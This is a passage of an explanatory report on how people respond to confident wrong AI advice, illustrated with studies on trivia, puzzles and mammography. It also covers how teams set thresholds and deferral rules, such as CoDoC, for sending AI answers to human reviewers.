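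| Internal probe | Often, on familiar data | Sometimes, on familiar data | Sometimes, on familiar data | Unreliable |

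## How people respond to confident wrong advice

A deference rule sends doubtful answers to reviewers on the assumption that the reviewers will catch the errors. Most of the checks described above also end with a person reading a flagged answer. In experiments, people often rely too much on wrong advice and too little on right advice. Which mistake does more damage depends largely on how often the AI is right on the cases they see.

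### Advice that is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always reply "I don't know". The researchers gave some of them access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and chose questions that it almost always got wrong.

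In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. Across all groups not paid for accuracy, the share of right answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Because the researchers assigned people at random, both groups should have known about the same number of answers, so some people with the AI must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

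These figures measure the effect of wrong advice, not the net effect of having an AI. When advice is usually good, following it is sensible, and a researcher can't easily tell sensible trust from blind trust. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided that problem by using questions on which following the AI hardly ever paid off. The net effect also depends on how much people gain when the advice is right. If the AI is right on a share a of cases, and accuracy rises by G points when it is right and falls by L points when it is wrong, then

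net effect = a × G − (1 − a) × L

In the experiments, L was about 18 points. If G were 50, access to the AI would raise overall accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases. But the experiments did not measure G, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. Newer models often answered five of the six questions correctly, so the 9.2% does not predict results for people who use them.

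People also struggle to tell from an explanation whether an AI is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates reached 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The second experiment varied the length of the explanations, and longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

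Some of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them across all levels of model confidence, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Someone who knew roughly how accurate a model normally is would therefore overestimate its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, which measures only ranking. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old.

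### Confidence that points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's expressed confidence changes people's decisions. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice marked as high, medium or low confidence. The advice came from a script that was right on ten of the puzzles. On the eight puzzles where right advice was marked high confidence and wrong advice low, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice. On the seven where right advice was marked low confidence and wrong advice high, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five puzzles had medium-confidence advice.

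In the first kind of advice, which the researchers call calibrated, high confidence always meant the answer was right and low confidence always meant it was wrong. On the seven reversed puzzles, the labels were always the wrong way round. Calibrated confidence normally separates right answers from wrong ones less cleanly, so the 18-point difference compares the best possible labels with the worst. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so difficulty or practice may account for part of the difference.

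Fregosi and colleagues measured over-reliance among people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. Their score divides how often these people ended up wrong by how often they stayed right. It was 0.46 when the AI expressed high confidence and 0.14 when it expressed low confidence. A similar score measures under-reliance among people who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, dividing how often they stayed wrong by how often they ended up right. This was about 0.5 with high confidence and about 6 with low confidence. Low confidence therefore made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also led most of those who started out wrong to ignore right advice.

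### Radiologists

Professionals' own knowledge does not always protect them from an AI's wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

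| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was fictitious, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. A more serious limit is that nobody read the images without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 may have been hard to rate even without the suggestions.

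In a study published in July 2026, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers found a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at those images with the tool, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the drop in cancers found, so looking less closely may explain only part of the drop.

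The readers did better with the tool on healthy cases where it had raised a false alarm. They correctly cleared 39% of these, compared with 21% when working alone. One healthy case had three marks, which the tool scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. Six of the ten readers had seen something suspicious in this case without the tool, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate, so the study shows how readers respond to its errors but can't be used to estimate how often patients would be affected.

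Two smaller studies suggest that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging stayed about the same. The aneurysm study had too few readers to establish that wrong AI output doesn't affect experts, and it clearly did affect the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study.

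### Good advice that people reject

The best-known evidence on the other side is a Stanford study, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). Participants got questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph shows or whether a comment is sarcastic. They answered on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then move their own. The AI was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, and people alone were right on 64% to 73%. In an earlier round of the same tasks, people had adjusted their responses only about half the time, even though the researchers had told them the advice was about 80% accurate.

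The researchers then made the AI sound surer than it was. They took the log-odds A of its original confidence, ln[p / (1 − p)], and displayed

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + exp[−(α|A| + β)])

choosing α and β with a statistical model of how people respond to advice. With α = 1 and β = 0.54, for example, 70% would become 80% and 90% would become 94%. Overstating confidence raised people's final accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account from the university's institute for human-centred AI. People had tended to ignore advice at 60% to 70% confidence and to act on it at 80% to 90%, so the exaggeration moved good advice into the range they took seriously.

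This result is compatible with the logic puzzle result. The formula never changes the AI's answers' order of confidence, so the surer answers were still more likely to be right, whereas the reversed labels destroyed that order. The Stanford AI was also much better than its users. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggeration added 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time but only 0.7 points when it was right 75%. Exaggeration would probably do harm if the advice were worse than people's own judgment.

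The experiment included no experts and gave no feedback on individual answers, and its "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend inflating confidence figures in practice. A deference rule would need the original figures, because inflated ones would let more wrong answers pass its threshold.

#### A contest with experienced players

Experienced quiz players made both kinds of mistake, but neither very often. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 players in nine teams, who competed alongside 16 AI systems. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been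 right 77.6% of the time.

When a team had started with a wrong answer and an AI offered the right one, the team failed to adopt it in 3.9% of 998 cases. When a team had started with the right answer, it switched to a wrong one in 1.7% of 666 cases. That is about 39 missed chances and 11 teams misled. (The two sets of cases can't overlap, yet together they exceed the 1,440 decisions that the researchers report, so the rates are approximate.)

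The 1.7% overstates how well the players resisted wrong advice, because in 604 of the 666 cases at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer. In the other 62, neither AI did, and the teams gave up their right answer in eight (12.9%). Teams kept their own mistakes 3.9% of the time overall, but they did so in 20 of the 31 cases (64.5%) where one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In the remaining cases the rate was only 2%. These numbers are small, but they add to the case against using a second model that shares the first one's errors. Such a model fails to expose an error and may also convince the reviewer that there isn't one.

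### Which mistake causes more errors

The number of errors of each kind depends on how often people have the opportunity to make them:

over-reliance errors = cases where the AI is wrong and the person right × share misled

under-reliance errors = cases where the AI is right and the person wrong × share who reject the advice

Suppose the invented team's reviewers would be right on 90% of cases if they worked alone, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If they saw the model's answers, the opportunities would be:

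| Cases | AI wrong, reviewer right | AI right, reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 below the threshold | 900 | 300 |
| 6,000 above the threshold | 162 | 582 |

If reviewers were equally prone to both mistakes, over-reliance would cause three times as many errors as under-reliance among the 4,000 cases, while under-reliance would cause 3.6 times as many as over-reliance among the 6,000. A deference rule therefore sends people the cases where seeing the model's answer is most likely to mislead them.

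Whether reviewers should still see the advice depends on how often it misleads them. At the quiz players' rates, it would correct about 288 of the reviewers' 300 mistakes below the threshold and create about 116 new ones, a clear gain. But if it misled them in more than 32% of the 900 cases, they would do better alone. In the mammography study, readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so they missed about 45% of the cancers they could find by themselves. At that rate, the advice would create about 405 errors, more than the 288 it would correct.

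The person's own confidence also matters. Quiz teams that were confident in a wrong first answer rejected the right one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Unsure teams were misled more often, at 8.8% compared with 1.3% for confident teams, though that figure is based on only 34 cases. Experts can also be certain and wrong, so assigning the most confident reviewers to prevent over-reliance may increase under-reliance instead.

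### Trust after a confident error

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn from the AI's mistakes. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when people discover those mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right and then learned the result. For one group, the confidence was a fair guide to accuracy throughout. For another, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong, with confidence between 70% and 100%.

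Five confident errors lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5 cents. People who had seen them later earned 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 cents in the comparison group. Five right answers given with low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents. A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets.

People regained their ability to judge the AI before they regained their trust in it. After question 40, those who had seen five confident errors correctly judged whether the AI was right 90% of the time, almost the same as the 92% for people who had seen none. Yet they still bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for the other group. The "slow recovery" took place within a session that lasted 6.7 minutes on average, and nobody measured whether the caution lasted until the next day.

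This is a reason to doubt that overstated confidence would keep working. The Stanford participants never learned which advice was wrong, so exaggeration could not lower their trust in the AI. Dhuliawala and colleagues make the same distinction and see no contradiction between the two results. A team that tells reviewers how their cases turned out is closer to the betting game.

In another part of the quiz contest, teams decided whether to let an AI answer before seeing its answer. They could mute an AI for the rest of a game after watching it make mistakes. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of their decisions came later than the best moment, often after the AI had lost them points.

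### Remedies

None of these researchers compared several remedies on the same task, so their effects can't be ranked exactly.

#### Answering before seeing the AI

In strict blind review, the reviewer's own answer stands, while in a looser form the reviewer then sees the AI's answer and may change theirs. The mammography readings without AI are close to the strict form. Readers caught 71% of the cancers the tool missed, compared with 39% when they used AI, but they lost the tool's help on false alarms, where they cleared 21% of healthy cases, compared with 39% with AI.

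The evidence for the looser form is weaker. The puzzle solvers, the Stanford participants and the quiz teams all answered first and still made both kinds of mistake. None of the three experiments had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much answering first helped. Gor and colleagues cite earlier research that reduced over-reliance by making people engage with the AI's explanations before deciding, but that is a different step from answering first.

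Blind review requires time for a full judgment on every case, including those where a glance would have confirmed the AI's answer. Showing advice also takes time. The mammography readers needed a median of 25 seconds for cases the tool left unmarked and 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks. Blind review has the advantage of recording the reviewer's own answer, so the team can count how often the AI misled reviewers and how often they rejected its help.

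#### Wording that expresses doubt

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence closely followed the wording. To simulate a model that expresses doubt when it should, the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

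However, their own answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning helps little if the reviewer can't find a better answer. The other drawback is that people in the puzzle experiment rejected most of the correct advice that came with low confidence.

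A more basic flaw in this remedy is that if the wording follows the model's confidence, a confident error comes with the words "I am sure", which makes people more likely to accept it. Doubtful wording can help with the 4,000 cases below the invented team's threshold, but not with the 180 errors above it unless another check gives a reason to doubt them.

#### Showing past accuracy

Knowing whether the AI had been right on 95% or only 60% of similar cases would guide a reviewer better than its tone. Gor and colleagues recommend showing accuracy by subject, but did not test this. Their teams improved as they watched the AI systems perform. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. The rounds had different themes, so differences in the questions may explain part of the improvement.

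A single overall accuracy figure seems to help less. The Stanford participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate and still underused it. People do distinguish between subjects to some extent on their own. When the AI in the betting game made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, people afterwards bet 5.0 cents on questions of the affected kind and 5.4 cents on the other kind. Their distrust still mostly spread to the other subject, and accuracy figures for each subject might help contain it.

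#### Withholding some advice

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or stayed silent on a random subset of the decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when it came less often, while others tended to accept less. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. All the advice was sound, so the experiment tests under-reliance on good advice and can't show whether silence helps people resist wrong advice.

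#### Payment for accuracy

Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically:

| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 39% | 34% |
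| AI advice, no payment | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI advice, payment | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Payment doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but restored only about a third of the accuracy they had lost because of it. Payment produced similar gains of 5 to 7 points in two earlier experiments, in which people had to ask for the advice. With their own money at stake, people who saw the advice lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions, while those without it lost about 4 cents. Larger rewards might do more, but the researchers did not test them.

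The experiments can't show how much good advice payment leads people to reject, because the AI gave hardly any. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, payment reduced their requests from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in another. Asking less often helped because the AI was nearly always wrong. The same caution could lower accuracy with an AI that is right 97% of the time, as the invented team's model is above its threshold.

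## Setting the threshold for accepting an answer

A team can set its threshold by comparing the expected cost of accepting an answer with the expected cost of having a person review it. Let p be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, L the loss from a wrong final answer, r the cost of a review, and h the chance that the answer is still wrong after review. Accepting costs pL on average. Reviewing costs r, plus hL for the errors that remain. The team should accept when

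pL < r + hL

or, after dividing by L, when

p < h + r/L

Suppose that a wrong answer costs the invented team 1,000, a review costs 15, and 1% of answers are still wrong after review. The limit on p is then 1% + 1.5% = 2.5%. The 6,000 confident answers have a mean stated confidence of 98%, which implies that p is 2%, but the error rate the team measures by grading answers is 3%:

| Error rate used | Cost of accepting, per case | Cost of reviewing, per case | Cheaper choice |
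|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, from stated confidence | 20 | 25 | Accept |
| 3%, from graded answers | 30 | 25 | Review |

If the team acts on stated confidence, it pays 30 per case instead of 25, which adds up to an extra 30,000 a month over 6,000 cases. A calibration gap of one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision.

The decision is just as sensitive to h. Setting h at 1% assumes that reviewers check the model's answer carefully against the case file. In an earlier example, reviewers who worked alone got 10% of cases wrong. If h were 10%, the limit on p would be 11.5%, and the team should accept all 6,000 answers because review would add errors. The team therefore has to measure h on confident answers too.

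The limit also changes with the loss from an error:

| Loss L | Limit on p | Cost of accepting at p = 3% | Cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 9 | 18 |
| 750 | 3% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 30 | 25 |
| 1,500 | 2% | 45 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.15% | 300 | 115 |
| 100,000 | 1.015% | 3,000 | 1,015 |

Stated confidence leads to the wrong decision only when L is between 750 and 1,500. At either error rate, the team should accept the answer if L is below that range and review it if L is above. As L grows, r/L approaches zero and the limit approaches h, so the cost of a review hardly matters and the team should choose whichever is wrong less often, the model's answer or the reviewed one.

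### From a limit on error to a threshold

The limit applies to each answer, so the average over all accepted answers can be misleading. If stated confidence were accurate, a limit of 2.5% would require a threshold of 97.5%. The team's threshold of 95% would be right for a loss of only 375, since 1% + 15/375 = 5%.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 6,000 answers have a stated confidence of 99% and contain 60 errors, while the other 2,000 have 96% and contain 120. The measured error rates are 1.5% and 6%, on either side of the limit:

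| Policy | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Accept all 6,000 | 180,000 |
| Review all 6,000 | 150,000 |
| Accept the 4,000 at 99% and review the 2,000 at 96% | 110,000 |

The idea of a penalty for refusing to answer goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best rejection rule for a pattern recognition system. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule that the system should answer when the expected loss is below the penalty for rejecting, and reject when it is above. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should answer only when the probability that its best label is right is above 1 − c. This is the team's rule with h = 0 and c = r/L. Because Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for rejection, it doesn't account for the fact that the person who receives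 the case might also be wrong.

The rule depends only on whether the chance of a right answer is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. A team can therefore tolerate poor calibration far from its threshold, but not near it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class.

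Some teams can't put a number on how bad an error is, for example because they would have to weigh harm to patients against hours of work. They can instead fix a target error rate and accept as many answers as it allows, or fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which is to accept answers whose expected loss is below a cut-off.

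The cut-off can differ, however. If the invented team aimed for an error rate of 2.5% among accepted answers, it could accept the 4,000 answers at 99% and about 1,140 of those at 96%, because the first group's low error rate would offset the second group's higher one. But each answer from the second group has an expected cost of 60 if accepted and 25 if reviewed, so this policy would cost about 40,000 a month more than the best one.

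### When the error rate is uncertain

A team can only estimate p. Suppose it has graded 100 confident answers and found one wrong, which gives an estimate of 1%. With L at 10,000 the limit is 1.15%, so a team using that estimate would accept the answer. But the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes values above the limit.

If the true error rate is 5.4%, accepting costs 540 per case and reviewing costs 115, so accepting loses the team 425 per case. If the rate is 1%, a needless review wastes 15. Even at 0.03%, where the model would be more accurate than the reviewers, a review wastes only about 112. The loss from accepting too readily grows with L, while a needless review wastes at most its own price as long as the reviewed answers are no worse than the model's. The upper end of the measured range is therefore the safer guide when L is large.

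A team that only wanted the lowest average loss would use the average of the plausible rates, weighted by how likely each is, instead of the upper end. If it considered every rate equally likely before grading, that average would be (1 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 2%. This is also above the limit, though using the upper end is stricter.

The extra caution is also justified because a team learns nothing from answers it accepts without checking. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a system that learns the right answer only when it sends a case to an expert. If its first estimate of the model's accuracy is too high, it stops sending the cases that would correct the estimate. Their method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy at each level of confidence, so experts see more cases from levels with little evidence. It also takes the length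 of the expert queue into account, so it accepts less reliable answers when the experts are busy.

Saketos and colleagues tested the method on two small Qwen3 models, using agreement among 20 answers as the measure of confidence. On medical exam questions, answers with full agreement were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. They measured each rule's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with an ideal rule that knows the true accuracies. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning rule. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement predicted accuracy better, the same rule was much more competitive. The experiments assume that experts are never wrong, so they show the value of measuring p but not of measuring h.

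### A penalty that matches the threshold

A team can build its threshold into the score it uses to compare models. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k, as in the earlier account of why models guess, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). Setting k = t/(1 − t) makes that limit equal to the team's threshold t. The penalty is 19 points at a threshold of 95% and 39 at 97.5%. This is Chow's rule in different units, with an abstention scoring 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scoring 1/(1 − t) points less.

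With a penalty of 19, the invented model's 6,000 confident answers score 5,820 − 19 × 180 = 2,400. With a penalty of 39, they score −1,200, so the model would have done better to abstain on all of them. At the higher penalty, the 4,000 answers at 99% alone score 1,600.

The penalty for wrong answers doesn't correct the model's confidence. At a threshold of 97.5%, the penalty is 39 points, so an answer with 98% confidence has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 39 = 0.2 points if that confidence is accurate. If such answers are right only 97% of the time, the expected score is −0.2.

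### Learning to defer

The basic rule uses one value of h for all cases, but a reviewer may be excellent on some and poor on others. Learning to defer instead estimates, for each case, the chance that the model is right and the chance that the reviewer is right. In the simplest version, which Nalisnick and colleagues describe, the case goes to the reviewer if the reviewer is more likely to be right. When the reviewer charges a fee, *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) also requires the expected reduction in loss to exceed that fee.

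With L at 1,000 and r at 15, the reviewer's chance of being right must be at least 1.5 percentage points above the model's:

| Model's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Net gain from review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 75 | Review |
| 90% | 88% | −35 | Accept |
| 98% | 99% | −5 | Accept |

The second case would go to a person under the team's 95% threshold, even though the person would probably do worse.

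To teach an AI system when to defer to a person, developers need past cases that include both the right answer and a person's answer. Many systems use a single neural network with one output for each label and an extra one for deferring.

Comparing the model's confidence with reviewers' accuracy fails if the model's high confidence scores are inaccurate. In an earlier example, 600 of the team's confident answers came from a new record format, and 120 of them were wrong. Suppose the model's stated confidence on these was 98%, while reviewers would have been right 95% of the time. A rule that accepts answers when the model's confidence is higher would accept all 600, including the 120 errors, where reviewers would have made about 30. A better estimate of the reviewers' accuracy would not help, because the error is in the model's stated confidence.

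Replacing stated confidence with measured accuracy helps only if accuracy is measured on small enough groups of answers. The model is right on 97% of all 6,000 confident answers, so a rule that used this average would still choose the model over reviewers who are right 95% of the time. The rule would need a separate measurement for the new format, where the model's accuracy is 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that the routing step makes the best choices only if its groups separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is better. The more specialised the person's knowledge, the finer those groups have to be. With fine enough groups, the routing step would contain so much information about when the person is right that the person might no longer be necessary.

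#### CoDoC

An influential medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). It is designed to work with an existing diagnostic AI without retraining it, and needs only past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better at each score, and it sends the clinician the cases in score ranges where the clinician does better. Because CoDoC learns from past diagnoses, it doesn't have to assume that the AI's scores are accurate.

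With few past cases, chance can make the clinician look better at some scores than at others, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing worked better than a plain search for the best thresholds when data were scarce, and made almost no difference when data were plentiful.

The researchers tested CoDoC on breast scans from 25,856 women in England, where two people normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC matched the usual process in finding cancers and raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 96.1% to 96.9%. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false alarms, though these rounded percentages imply about 20%. Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

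On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems for detecting signs of tuberculosis. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether any rule based on the AI's score could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and even fitted the rule directly to the test cases, but found almost no room for improvement. This check takes little effort and can keep a team from building a rule that can't work. All of these results come from simulations with recorded opinions, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if CoDoC were used to select their cases.

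#### Later systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 choose who reviews a case and what help the reviewer gets. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it looks for an expert who is good at distinguishing the remaining labels. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the confident error rate can exceed 5%. For example, if 60% of sets had one label and every set that missed the right label was among them, 5/60, or about 8%, of the accepted answers would be wrong.

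*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) chooses an expert and any extra information to buy for that expert, adding both fees to the expected loss. A weaker expert with good information can therefore be a better choice than a stronger one without it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies an approach similar to CoDoC's to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

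#### How the rule changes the reviewers

These methods usually assume that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the rule sends them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that it can. The paper first showed that three common deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. On chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed the rarer condition, the methods sent people 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

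Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mix. The researchers suggest that a long run of the same answer made people doubt correct judgments, as it can in a multiple-choice exam. That explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and the task needed no expertise.

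Telling reviewers why they received a case may also affect how well they judge it. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in 2025 that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. A team should therefore measure h on cases the rule sends to reviewers, with the same messages reviewers will see in practice.

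### When a team can beat both of its members

The hypothetical team's rule can produce fewer errors than either the model or the reviewers alone. In 10,000 cases, the model alone makes 1,180 errors, and reviewers with a 10% error rate make 1,000. Under the rule, the team accepts the model's answers in 6,000 cases, 180 of which are wrong, and sends the other 4,000 to reviewers. If the reviewers' errors are spread evenly across cases, they make 400 errors on those, for a total of 580.

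Now suppose the reviewers find the same cases difficult as the model does, so that 900 of their 1,000 errors are among those 4,000 cases. The team's total is then 1,080 errors, which is worse than the reviewers alone. The team beats the reviewers only if the model makes fewer errors than they would on the 6,000 accepted cases. It beats the model only if the reviewers make fewer errors than the model would on the other 4,000. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether either condition is met. All five tuberculosis systems were more accurate than the radiologists, yet CoDoC improved three of them by using the radiologists on selected cases.

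In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI beat the better of the two in only 30% of cases. Their theory gives a critical value for the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's. They argue that at or above this value, no rule based on the two members' answers and confidence can beat the better member.

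Across 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, the average gain was 4.2% when the correlation was below the critical value. At or above it, the gain was 0.3%, which could be due to chance. This supports the general idea that shared errors limit what a team can gain.

The formula itself is less useful to a team. It assumes two possible answers, confidence that follows a bell curve and no severe overconfidence, and it holds only when accuracy is near 50%. For two members with the same accuracy a, it gives a critical correlation of a²/(1 − a). That is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu also write that the critical value falls as accuracy rises, but in the formula it rises. A team whose members are each right about 90% of the time would do better to count errors on both sides of its threshold, as described above.

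Low overlap is not enough if the rule can't identify which member to trust. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model instead of a person. One fast model was right 59% of the time and the reasoning model 69%, but together they reached 82% when the fast model passed on half its decisions. The fast model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.87. Two other fast models were more accurate before any training on the task, but their confidence was uninformative, and using it to choose which decisions to pass on worked no better than choosing at random.

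Good calibration doesn't guarantee a gain either. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that no fixed rule for combining the calibrated confidence of two or more predictors, apart from trivial rules, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst predictor.

Combining answers can even create confident errors. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses which reviewers to pay for and combines their answers with the model's probabilities, assuming that people's answers and the model's are independent once the true answer is known. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a yes/no answer, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time agrees. Under that assumption, the odds that the answer is right are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%, enough to pass a threshold of 97.5%. If the reviewer relied on the same clue as the model and would always agree with it, the probability would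 still be 90%.

In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues where people and a classifier judged the same images, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combined result. But in a test on skin images, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined result when it was paired with a simulated person who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The classifier's calibration was therefore useful to the team when the person and the classifier had separate information.

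If a person makes the final decision, the gain also depends on whether they follow good advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people follow an AI less when it often contradicts them on cases where they feel sure. Under that assumption, an AI that corrects confident mistakes loses influence over the cases where people are unsure and need it most. They propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be accurate where they are unsure. In tests that simulated decisions from real data on people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard AI. But the first model would also agree with people when they were confidently wrong, so the team would lose a chance to catch those errors.

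## Limits on the rule and audits of accepted answers

A rule based on confidence alone treats every answer with 98% confidence the same. Some of those answers may be based on records in a format the model often misreads, and others may settle a payment 100 times larger than usual. A team can add limits that send such answers to a person, however confident the model is. The team can also check a random sample of the answers it still accepts.

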